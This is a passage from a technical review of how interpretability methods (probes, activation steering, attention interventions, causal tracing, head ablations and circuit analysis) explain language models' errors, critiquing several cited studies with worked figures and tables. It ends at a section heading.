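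For each model, they fitted probes on 200 prompts, chose the layer using another 200, and reported results on a final 200. On the prompts that a model got wrong, the probe identified the correct task 19.6 percentage points more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing at random among the eight tasks (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6 points).

Probe accuracy on errors averaged about 32%, so the right answer was not readable on about two thirds of them. Accuracy ranged from below the baseline in two models to 65% in OPT-1.3B. It also depended on the task. In a separate reimplementation with four pairs and no random tokens, the probe identified the correct task on 47% to 80% of errors in eight models, against a baseline of 25%. When a later instruction in the prompt replaced the original pairing, probe accuracy on errors fell close to the baseline. These results are evidence that the right answer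 remains readable in some failures, but they don't show that it does in failures generally.

Ravulapalli and colleagues decided before the main experiment not to report probe accuracy for any model expected to make fewer than 30 errors on the test prompts. With 30 errors, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Two models fell below this minimum, including Qwen2.5-14B, which made only about four errors.

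A probe might do well by picking the last task in the list, or any task in the prompt, without using the pairing of names with tasks. As a control, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about all eight names in turn. A probe whose answer didn't depend on the name would be right one time in eight. The actual probes changed their answers with the name, beating that baseline by an average of 37.1 points. The control includes prompts the models answered correctly as well as errors, which probably helps explain why its margin is larger. It would be more convincing on errors alone, because errors may cluster at particular places in the list, and a probe that always picked one of those places could then beat 12.5% without using the pairing.

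They also tried to repair the errors. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they changed the residual stream *h* at the last position:

new *h* = *h* + 0.5 × (length of *h*) × (direction from the model's answer to the probe's answer)

The direction came from the average residual streams for the two tasks, so the method did not use the correct answer. The prompts in this experiment had six pairs and 256 distracting tokens. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, four of which are in the table, by an average of 16.8 points. The columns under "errors corrected" show the results of steering towards the probe's answer, pushing by the same amount in a random direction, and steering towards the correct answer.

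| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected: probe's answer | Errors corrected: random | Errors corrected: correct answer | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% | 94% |

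In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering towards the correct answer fixed almost every error, so the main obstacle was the probe. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the same steering fixed only 18% of errors, so changing the residual stream at that layer gave little control over the output. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite studies by Roy and colleagues and by Basu and colleagues in which steering failed to correct errors that a probe could detect. They did not rerun those tasks, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the task or the method.

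The repair shows that a researcher can read the right answer and write it back in a form that changes the output. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on the same signal, or why it failed to use it. On errors, the output was no less sensitive than usual to small changes along the direction that represents the pairing. In the formula margin = *g* × *u* − *c*, this suggests that *g*, the share of the signal that later layers carry through, was not reduced. The errors would then come from a weaker signal (lower *u*) or a stronger competitor (higher *c*), and the low probe accuracy on most errors makes a weaker signal a serious possibility.

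### Images in which the model attends to the evidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, looked for a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. They used a dataset in which people had marked the part of each image that contains the answer, such as a line of text on a receipt. In the deeper layers, the marked region received more attention than the rest of the image, whether or not the model answered correctly. They conclude that the models often find the evidence and then fail to use it.

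The comparison supports a weaker claim than Gong's does, because it averages attention over all the errors. Suppose the marked region gets four times as much attention as the rest of the image on 60% of errors, and the same attention as the rest on the other 40%. The average is then 2.8 times as much, which looks like successful attention despite the 40% of errors on which the model didn't favour the evidence. The comparison also doesn't show whether attention favours the evidence as strongly on errors as on correct answers. A researcher would need to report the share of errors, and the share of correct answers, on which the model's attention was concentrated on the evidence.

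As a test, Liu and colleagues darkened the areas of the image that received little attention in the layers that best located the evidence, then asked the models the question again. Across eight models, the share of answers that matched exactly rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. Simply telling the models to focus on the relevant evidence made almost no difference.

Two features of the experiment make this gain harder to interpret. First, the new prompt also included an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. Exact match is strict about wording, so that instruction could have raised the score without any change to the image. The plain instruction to focus did not include it, and the experiment did not test the new prompt with the original image. Second, for four of the eight models, the attention came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B,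 because extracting it from the original models took too much memory. An improvement in those four can't show that their own attention was on the evidence. The overall result doesn't depend on this substitution, because the four models that used their own attention gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

In the *Mind's Eye* study of visual puzzles, the correct option received almost no more attention than the wrong options when the model failed. Reading a date from a receipt takes less reasoning than mentally folding paper, but the contrast is still a reason not to assume that these models generally fail by attending to the evidence without using it.

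### Finding the stage that fails

When a task has several steps, a researcher can check which intermediate results are still readable on errors and where they disappear. *Reading Between the Dots* does this for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had to retrieve the atomic numbers of two elements and add them. On correct examples, the first number appears at the early filler dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in late layers just before the answer. On errors, the two numbers usually appear without the sum.

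The table shows the share of examples in which each value was among the two highest-scoring candidates read from the residual stream at the dots. In the last two tasks, the model has to recall a name and give one of its letters.

| What the study looked for | DeepSeek V3: correct | DeepSeek V3: errors | Kimi K2: correct | Kimi K2: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both atomic numbers | 34% | 55% | 72% | 82% |
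| Their sum | 21.7% | 2.0% | 11.2% | 0.7% |
| Name of an element | 77% | 84% | 68% | 65% |
| Name of a capital city | 58% | 48% | 58% | 42% |

The atomic numbers have higher percentages on errors, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were clearer. Only two values fit in the top two, so a missing sum leaves more room for the atomic numbers.

With the capitals, by contrast, the city's name itself was readable less often on errors, so in some cases the model had probably not recalled it. The difference is clear for Kimi K2 (101 errors) and borderline for DeepSeek V3 (144 errors). The method can therefore distinguish a failure to recall from a failure to combine, at least on average. However, it converts internal states into scores for words and numbers, so it cannot distinguish a sum that the model represented in some other form from one it never computed.

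The study also tested whether the model uses what the dots contain. It took pairs of questions that differed in only one element and copied the stored attention keys and values at the dots from one question's run into the other's. In the run that received them, the answer to the first question rose 70 places in the ranking of possible next tokens. Copying only the 12 positions where the changed number was readable raised it 65 places, and copying the other 41 raised it 12, so most of the effect comes from the readable positions. The model had answered both questions in every pair correctly, so the experiment shows that the model uses the numbers when it succeeds, but not whether they have the same influence when it fails.

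The mechanism isn't always intact on failed examples. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) studied a transformer that works through equations in repeated passes. On some of its errors, the heads responsible for finding a variable gave almost no attention to the correct position. Other errors showed a similar drop in a different internal measure. A model's errors can have several causes, so an average over all the errors might not describe any single error.

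### Comparing conditions instead of examples

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models to count how often a word occurs in a list. Given "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, three of the models answered 8 or 14. One possible explanation is that repeating a word makes attention collapse onto a few positions. To test this, Venkatesh measured the entropy of attention over the list (higher entropy means more even attention) and compared it with the entropy for a list in which "banana" replaced one "apple".

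The entropies were nearly the same. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, they were 2.17 for the list of apples and 2.13 for the list with a banana. Perfectly even attention over ten words would give 2.30. The study concludes that attention can't explain why the models fail on one list and not the other.

But all five models also failed on the list with the banana. For the three models that could not count the apples, this compares two failures, and we would expect similar attention in both if the same attention problem caused them. The list of ten different words would have been a better comparison for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which counted those words correctly, but Llama-3.2-3B got that list wrong too.

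Even with a suitable comparison, two conditions with one prompt each provide very little evidence. The entropy for each was an average over all layers, which could hide a large change in the few heads that do the counting. Entropy also measures how evenly attention is spread, not which words receive it. A researcher could avoid some of these problems by generating hundreds of lists with different words and lengths, measuring attention in each head, and comparing right answers with wrong ones among lists of the same length. For example, Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for ten apples but gives the right count for ten repetitions of the digit 1. Qwen2.5-1.5B counts repeated words correctly up to eight and then starts to fail.

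The probe results in this study have a similar weakness. In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe predicted the correct count almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.99) from every layer after the input. But in all 13 prompts, the count equaled the length of the list, so the probe could have relied on prompt length, which a transformer represents anyway because it tracks token positions. Lists of equal length with different numbers of apples would show whether the model represents the count itself.

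Venkatesh also traced the wrong answer to an MLP layer near the end of the network. In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading digit changed to 8 at layer 14, while the correct answer, 10, stayed among the five most likely. Setting that layer's output to zero never produced the right count, even though the pattern looks like interference from a stronger wrong answer. The model still answered 8 for ten apples, and it answered 16 for twelve. The results were better in Llama-3.2-3B, where replacing the output of a late MLP layer with its average from lists of different words gave the right count for 8, 9 and 11 apples, but not for 10, 12 or 15. A late MLP layer clearly affects the wrong answer in both models, but it can't be the whole explanation in the smaller one.

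### Readable information and used information

The general objection to most of these studies is that a probe can find information that the model never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this point to Hewitt and Liang (2019) and Elazar et al. (2021). Elazar et al. removed the information that a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that how well a probe could read information was a poor guide to how much the task depended on it.

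*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between what a probe could read and what influenced the answer in a transformer that counts objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the image that contained objects, but these parts no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, they did influence the answer, but the probe could read the count from them only weakly. A researcher who chose the layer with the best probe accuracy would therefore have examined one where these parts no longer affected the answer.

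Researchers can also misjudge where the information was lost. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer using only examples that the model had answered wrongly. The probe recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The paper presents this as evidence that the value was present but not used. But the model computes its logits directly from the final layer's state, so the correct value might still have had a high logit, just below that of the model's answer.

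*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point with a model that always gives the same answer. Suppose that answer A always has a logit of 1, while B has a logit of 0.9 when B is correct and 0 when it isn't. The model always answers A. On every error a probe can tell that B is correct, but so can anyone who looks at B's logit. No information disappeared before the output, and the model only ranked the two answers wrongly. In general,

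uncertainty given the internal state ≤ uncertainty given the logits ≤ uncertainty given the answer

where each term is the remaining uncertainty about which answer is correct. A probe that does better than the model's answer might therefore be doing no better than its logits. To find out, a researcher can train a second probe on the logits and compare the two on the same errors. Gong's study comes close to this, because it compared the probe with the model's graded preference for "match" and not only with its final answer. The gap between 1.00 and 0.63 suggests that most of the information about distance really was missing from the output.

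Some easy controls help show what a probe is detecting. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), which studies models that reason in writing, recommends training the same probe on shuffled labels and checking whether position in the text alone predicts the answer. It also recommends a probe for what the model is about to write next, because a probe that seems to detect the final answer may only be detecting a number that is about to appear. For probes that fail, the paper suggests planting a known signal in the data to see whether the probe could have detected it, since a probe may fail even when the information is there.

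The hard part of claiming that a mechanism was intact on errors is showing that the model uses the same information when it succeeds. Its failure to use the information on errors doesn't undermine the claim, since that failure is the finding. But if the model doesn't use the information when it succeeds either, the probe has found a by-product, and we can't tell from a by-product's presence on errors whether the mechanism worked. *Reading Between the Dots* has the best evidence of use, because copying the readable positions changed the answers to questions the model could solve. Gong showed that the attention heads matter and that distracting letters do harm, but did not intervene on the information about distance that the probe read. One way to do so would be to take lures that a model correctly rejects, erase the direction the probe uses, and see whether the model starts to accept them.

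## Checking the correlation against interventions

If a mechanism was too weak on the examples a model got wrong, strengthening it on those examples should make the model answer them correctly. This tests the explanation more directly than a per-example correlation, because it changes the mechanism instead of only comparing examples. The test can still mislead, mainly because strengthening the mechanism enough will also correct errors that had another cause.

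### Strengthening the mechanism on failed examples

The formula margin = *g* × *u* − *c* shows how far to strengthen the signal *u*. The three errors from the first section each have a margin of −0.5. Setting *u* to its usual 5 raises the margin to 3.5 in the error caused by a weak signal. The margin stays the same in the errors caused by a stronger competitor (*c*) and a loss in later layers (*g*), because *u* was already 5. Setting *u* to 10 corrects all three errors. Correcting an error by strengthening the signal is therefore evidence of a weak mechanism only if *u* is raised to about its usual level on correct answers.

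Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested a repair on dialogues in which a user changes a preference several times. The models often gave an old preference when asked for the latest one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on old values rather than the current one was 19.4 percentage points higher on failures, after adjusting for prompt length. To redirect attention, the researchers added a bias *β* to the attention scores of the current value and subtracted *β* from those of the old values. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so this multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by *e*^(2*β*), or about 7.4 when *β* is 1.

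When they adjusted *β* for each prompt to reach a target ratio, the repair corrected 84% to 95% of the old-value errors in five models, and at least 98% of the correct answers stayed correct. Changing random heads or random positions gave smaller gains, and reversing the bias lowered accuracy. The repair has to know which value is current, so it might be giving the model the answer. For comparison, they wrote the current value into the prompt as a reminder. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reminder raised accuracy from 42% to 65% and redirecting attention raised it to 89%, but the reminder worked better in the Qwen and Mistral models.

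This is good evidence that attention controls the answer in these dialogues, but weaker evidence that a lack of attention caused the errors. The 19.4-point difference comes from Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers used one fixed *β* and corrected only 208 of 487 old-value errors. In the other models, the repair could have worked whatever caused the errors if the target ratio was higher than the ratio on answers the models get right unaided.

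Interference can also lower attention to the right item, because attention weights sum to one. If the current value and one old value have equal scores and nothing else receives attention, each gets half. With four old values, the current one gets a fifth, even though its score is the same. Guo and colleagues found evidence of this in Qwen. They paired 120 failed prompts with successful ones in which the earlier values belonged to other variables, then copied attention keys from the successful runs into the failed ones. Copying the keys at the old values restored 49% of the difference in margin between the two runs. Copying the keys at the current value moved the margin 21% in the wrong direction. Strong competitors seem to have caused the failures on these prompts, although a researcher measuring attention to the current value would have called that value weak.

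A repair also needs a comparison with random changes, because these correct some errors too. Ravulapalli and colleagues, for example, corrected some errors with random pushes to the residual stream. For sets of heads, the usual control is a random set with the same number of heads in each layer. In Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues corrected 38.4% of old-value errors by removing heads they had identified as promoting old values, and 8.7% by removing layer-matched random heads.

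One random set of heads is not enough for comparison, as Kadir and Sonntag (2026) show in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* In a model that answers questions about images, they studied heads chosen because they attend to the relevant part of the picture. They made 100 such heads attend either to the region with the right answer or to a wrong one, and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. Across random sets of heads from the same layers, the difference ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so using only one random set could have led to almost any conclusion. None of the 12 sets of chosen heads did reliably better than its random sets.

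Blocking attention to the image in two of the chosen sets of heads had effects 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average for 250 random sets. The model depended on these heads, but forcing their attention worked no better than forcing the attention of other heads. However, the forcing was extreme, and Kadir and Sonntag report a pilot experiment in which weaker steering seemed to distinguish several chosen sets from random ones.

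### Attention and pronouns in translation models

After correlating each head's attention from pronoun to noun with correctness, Mąka and colleagues forced that attention to a chosen value *C* and measured the translation models' accuracy again, for German and for French. They did this by giving the noun's tokens a new attention score:

new score = ln(*S* × *C* / (*n* × (1 − *C*)))

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the noun, and *S* is the sum of the exponentials of all the other tokens' scores. With *S* = 4, a noun of one token and *C* = 0.99, the exponential of the new score is 396, so the noun's weight is 396/(396 + 4), or 0.99. The other tokens share the remaining 1% in their original proportions. Setting *C* to 0.01 instead gives the noun almost no weight.

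The best head in the smaller model, OpusMT, is in the last layer of the decoder, the part of the network that generates the translation. Its attention from the German pronoun to the German noun had a correlation above 0.3 with correctness in all three versions of the model. When accuracy is near 80%, a normally distributed measure can have a correlation of at most about 0.7. Forcing the attention to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and forcing it to 0.99 raised it by more than 5.

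| Earlier sentences the model sees | Normal accuracy | Accuracy at 0.99 | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 87.2% | 31% |
| One | 78.4% | 83.5% | 24% |
| Three | 79.1% | 86.3% | 34% |

For this head the correlation and the intervention agree, but forcing it to give the noun 0.99 of its attention reduced the number of errors by a third at most. In the version that sees one earlier sentence, the researchers also tried intermediate values, and accuracy mostly rose steadily with the forced attention. The gain at 0.99 is therefore probably close to the most this head could contribute, and weak attention in it can explain only a minority of the errors.

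Mąka and colleagues report accuracy over all the sentences, so the shares are net. The intervention may have repaired more errors than these shares suggest while making some correct answers wrong. Results for each sentence would also have allowed a stronger test. If weak attention caused the errors, the repaired sentences should mostly be those on which the head had attended little to the noun.

Other heads may account for some of the remaining errors. When Mąka and colleagues forced the attention of two helpful heads at once, the joint gain fell short of the sum of the separate gains by less than 30%. With a 20% shortfall, for example, separate gains of 5 and 3 points would give a joint gain of 6.4 points. They also used other data to train single heads to attend more strongly. This raised the accuracy of the version without context from 81.5% to 86.4% and barely changed general translation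 quality. The benefit therefore does not depend on overwriting the attention each time.

Across all the heads, the correlations only partly matched the effects of the interventions. Some heads with low correlations had large effects. For example, one decoder head in the larger model, NLLB-200, gave the noun little attention, but forcing it to attend to the noun raised accuracy on German by as much as 3 points. An attention weight that stays near zero has almost no variation to correlate with correctness. Mąka and colleagues call such heads underutilised, which seems right, but the heads' inactivity can't explain why the model got one sentence wrong and another right.

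In NLLB-200 for German, cutting the attention of the head with the highest correlation lowered accuracy, but forcing more attention did not raise it. Mąka and colleagues interpret this as a head already working as well as it can. Low attention in this head might be a sign that an earlier layer had already misprocessed the sentence, in which case directing the head's attention to the right noun would not help. Several other heads attended to the relevant word, but neither cutting nor forcing their attention changed accuracy. The researchers suspect that these heads serve other tasks, though compensation by other heads could produce the same result.

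They also disregarded any loss of accuracy at 0.99 and any gain at 0.01. Disregarding losses at 0.99 is reasonable because forcing attention onto the noun takes it away from other words the head may depend on. Disregarding gains at 0.01 leaves out heads that push the model away from the right answer, which a head can do even if its activity tracks the answer well.

### When two causal measures disagree

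The effect of one intervention does not necessarily predict the effect of another. The best-known example is *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which examined the assumption that researchers should edit a learned fact in the layer where the model stores it.

To find that layer, researchers used causal tracing. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. After random noise in the words "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. Tracing copies internal values from the clean run back into the noisy run, a few layers at a time:

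tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (clean probability − noisy probability)

An effect of 1 means the copied values fully restored the answer. The researchers then edited each fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer. They measured the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

Hase and colleagues computed both quantities for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If the assumption were right, edits in a layer would have worked better for facts with a large tracing effect there. At layer 6, where the editing method normally works, the correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

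A weakness of that first result is that the edits' success varied little, which left little for tracing to explain. The edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% in every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also tested other methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2%. The null result therefore doesn't depend on edits that almost always worked.

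Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where the model carries information about the fact, while editing finds where a change can override it. Many layers could hold a given fact, so an edit in one may outweigh what the others have stored. They still see some use in tracing, since it helped to show that the last word of the subject matters, and edits aimed at that word work better on average.

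Later work has supported part of this reading and qualified the rest. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced one fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt phrased it. This is only one example, but it adds to the doubt that a fact can be traced to a single layer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (a different Guo from the dialogue study), agree that tracing is a poor guide to editing. When they chose which components to edit by measuring effects on the output, the edits often did no better than edits to the whole model. But when they edited the layers that look up facts about a subject, the changes held up better under multiple-choice questions and later retraining. Understanding the steps of a mechanism may therefore help in choosing where to edit, even when measuring its effect on the output does not. These comparisons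 use average results, so they don't test whether the mechanism predicts success on individual facts.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, raise a problem that applies to repairs. They used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the likely place where it represents truthfulness. With a standard steering method, changing these heads made answers more truthful than changing random heads did. But when they trained the best possible change for each set, the random heads did about as well. They also tried changing 24 heads one at a time. Five of these changes worked as well as retraining across the whole model, and none of those five heads had scored well on the probes.

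A change optimised to produce correct answers may succeed almost anywhere in the network, so a repair is stronger evidence about a mechanism when it only restores a signal that the mechanism normally produces. The intervention also has to match the claim. For example, ablating a head tests only whether the model relies on that head.

### Whether causal features predict errors better

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a measure with a known causal role predicts correctness better. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including the name-copying task. For each task, they started from a simple account of how the model solves it. The account for name copying has one intermediate variable, which is whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. They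 then searched for the part of the residual stream that carries this variable by swapping candidate parts between prompts and checking whether the answers changed as the account predicts.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, tests each new prompt with the same kind of swap, copying the variable from the new prompt into runs on other prompts that the model answers correctly. If the copied value stands for "second name", the model should now give the second name in those prompts. The score measures how reliably this happens, and a high score predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

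The table compares this score with the model's confidence and with a probe that the researchers trained to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. The table gives the best of several versions of the confidence measure. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Task | AUC: confidence | AUC: probe | AUC: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
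| Name copying, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Checking a price range | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Checking a price range, other currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Exam questions | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Exam questions with a distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The probe sometimes did better than the causal method on familiar prompts, but its advantage disappeared when the prompts changed in ways that shouldn't matter. Counterfactual simulation was best in 8 of 10 such settings. It helped least on the exam questions, which cover so many subjects that the researchers could describe only their shared multiple-choice format.

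The almost perfect score on name copying may be less impressive than it looks, because the method lets researchers work out the variable's expected value from either the prompt or the model's answer. If they use the prompt, they are partly checking the model against a solution they already know. The probes' loss of accuracy suggests an easy check for any per-example correlation. A researcher can change the currency sign or the language of the names and see whether the correlation still holds. If it doesn't, it probably depended on something particular to the original prompts.

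Features with larger causal effects generally predicted correctness better, but the study also found some in early layers that had strong effects and predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### A faulty ablation

When a correlation and an ablation disagree, the ablation may be at fault. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026; a different Huang) reports an error in existing code for removing single heads. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a vector of 768, multiplies it by a matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each number in the result can depend on all 12 heads. The code set 64 numbers to zero after the multiplication, so it removed a mixture of all the heads' contributions.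 The correct method sets the head's own 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication.

Huang compared the two versions on a task in which the model is given four words and then has to complete the same sequence. Across the model's 144 heads, their effects correlated at only *r* = 0.057, and none of the five heads that looked most important in one version were among the top five in the other. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. A researcher who compared the faulty effects with per-example correlations would have found little agreement and might have blamed the correlations. A short test is enough to check that the ablation changes only the chosen head's numbers in the vector before the multiplication, as it should in the correct version.

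The correct ablation passed stricter checks. Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the examples and measured them on the other half, where removing one lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average. Removing a random head lowered it by 0.03 on average, or 0.05 if the head came from the same layers as the chosen ones, and none of 1,000 random sets of either kind reached 0.41. But when Huang tested the same five heads on arithmetic, it was unclear whether they mattered more for copying. Their extra effect on copying was 0.14 (*p* = 0.078), and only 0.06 in a larger repeat (*p* = 0.274). So removing a head can have a larger effect than removing random ones without showing whether the head belongs to the mechanism in question or does something more general.

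### Combining the two results

In the table below, an intervention counts as having an effect if it changes the model's answers more than many matched random interventions do. Strengthening heads can give different results from removing them, so a researcher should record which intervention produced the effect.

| Correlates with correctness? | Does intervention have an effect? | What a researcher can conclude | What remains to check |
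|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The mechanism affects answers and differs between successes and errors. It was too weak on the errors that a return to its usual level repairs. | Whether those are the errors on which it was low, and how many others remain |
| Yes | No | The measure can help to predict errors on similar prompts, but it does not explain them. | Difficulty, other components that carry the same information, compensation, and mistakes in the intervention |
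| No | Yes | The mechanism can change answers, but its natural variation does not account for which examples fail. | A competing component, a loss in later layers, or a relation that differences in difficulty hide |
| No | No | There is no evidence that the mechanism matters for these errors, within the range tested. | Whether the tests could have detected an effect, and whether a backup hid it |

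## Testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's own wrong answers

Correlations and interventions both require a researcher to choose a component to measure or change, so they can miss a competing component that nobody has looked for. With a circuit, the researcher can also ablate everything outside it, run what is left on the prompts the model got wrong, and check whether it makes the same mistakes. If the circuit answers those prompts correctly, the errors depended on something outside it.

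### Correct agreement and error agreement

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, on a task about documenting code, and in six settings from a public benchmark. In each case the model and the circuit choose from a fixed list of candidates, and the candidate with the highest logit counts as the answer. The test produces three numbers:

correct agreement = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is right)

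error agreement = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is wrong)

gap = correct agreement − error agreement

The name-copying task has only two candidates, so a circuit that disagrees with the model on an error must have answered correctly. A circuit that picked names at random would still score 50% on error agreement, and one that always picked the wrong name would score 100%, so error agreement means little without correct agreement. With more candidates, the circuit can also give a different wrong answer from the model's, and Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting how often that happens.

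The test covered four circuits for name copying. Wang and colleagues built the first by hand, and automated methods found the others. ACDC starts from the whole model and removes connections that barely affect the output. EAP-IG ranks connections by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. Edge Pruning trains a gate for each connection, and each gate ends up open or shut. All three automated methods selected connections by how well the circuit matched the model's full output, including on its errors, and not by whether the circuit gave the right answer.

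The table shows the results of replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences. The average score is the circuit's average margin divided by the model's, after subtracting the average margin of an empty circuit from both.

| Circuit | Average score | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
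| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

A score above 1 means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the model does. A circuit that corrects the model's mistakes therefore gets a higher average score, although it is a worse account of those mistakes. EAP-IG's circuit has the highest error agreement, but it is by far the largest, with 6,498 connections compared with 402 for ACDC's.

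### How an average hides the missed errors

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of the 100,000 test prompts. The hand-built circuit's agreement with the model over all prompts is therefore

0.99116 × 99.5% + 0.00884 × 15.2% = 98.8%

This figure would be 99.5% if the circuit had reproduced every error and 98.6% if it had reproduced none. The average margin is just as insensitive. If the circuit changed the margin on every error from −0.5 to 1.5, the average over all prompts would rise by 0.018, compared with the model's average of about 3.5. A circuit can therefore easily score 0.956 while missing most of the errors.

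In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the two Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Its average margin was within 0.1 of the model's, while their full circuit's differed by 0.46. Heads that push against the right answer are obvious candidates for causing the model's errors, but a researcher who compares only average margins has no reason to keep them in the circuit.

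Averaging over prompts can hide the fact that some of them use a different mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, but a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. They also compared variants of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. A circuit averaged over all prompts might likewise be a poor description of the ones the model gets wrong, though this study did not compare successes with errors.

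The rarity of errors explains at most part of the gap between how well a circuit matches right answers and how well it matches errors. In the benchmark, Gemma-2-2B answered hard multiple-choice science questions, and it got 38.4% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues used to find the circuit wrong. With 1% of the connections kept, the circuit matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

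Giving errors more weight in the search helped circuits reproduce more of the model's errors, but they reproduced fewer of its correct answers. In a follow-up on name copying with ACDC, the researchers gave errors half of the total weight. Average error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 prompts with the usual error rate, a circuit with these averages would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

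### Exceptions and close calls

The gap between the circuit's agreement with the model on right answers and on errors was smaller in the documentation task and sometimes reversed. In this task, a four-layer model reads a Python function and must choose the next argument name in its documentation from 14 candidates. It gets about 35% of the prompts wrong. The hand-built circuit matched 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its errors when averages replaced the activations in the rest of the model. When values from another prompt replaced those activations, the gap shrank from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because agreement on right answers fell to 47.2%.

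The EAP-IG circuit was a real improvement. With averages as replacements, it matched 65.6% of the model's right answers and 69.4% of its errors, while random choice among 14 candidates would match about 7%. It reproduced the most errors of any circuit tested on this task, but it also had the lowest average score, 0.651, so a researcher choosing by that score would have rejected it.

We would expect a circuit to reproduce the model's errors somewhat less often than its correct answers, even if it contains the cause of every error. Models tend to make errors when the margin between answers is small, and ablation changes every margin a little, so it will flip more close answers than clear ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's.

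Matching removed the gap between correct agreement and error agreement in some benchmark settings. For Llama-3.1-8B on the hard science questions, with 2% of the connections kept, correct agreement was 80.0% over all correct answers but 46.7% over the matched ones, below the error agreement of 54.9%. On an easier set of questions, Gemma's circuits kept gaps of 15 to 21 points at several sizes.

Large gaps remained on name copying. The researchers could match 805 of the 884 errors. The table below shows the share of prompts on which each circuit picked the wrong name, calculated from their results for these close calls.

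| Circuit | Wrong name when the model is right | Wrong name when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 5.1% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 8.9% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 18.1% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 7.0% | 11.1% |

The difference between the columns indicates how well a circuit separates the model's errors from equally close calls that it got right. For ACDC the columns hardly differ, so its circuit contains almost no information about why the model got one close call wrong and another right. EAP-IG's circuit contains a good deal more, but still fails to reproduce over half of the errors.

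### Putting the missing heads back

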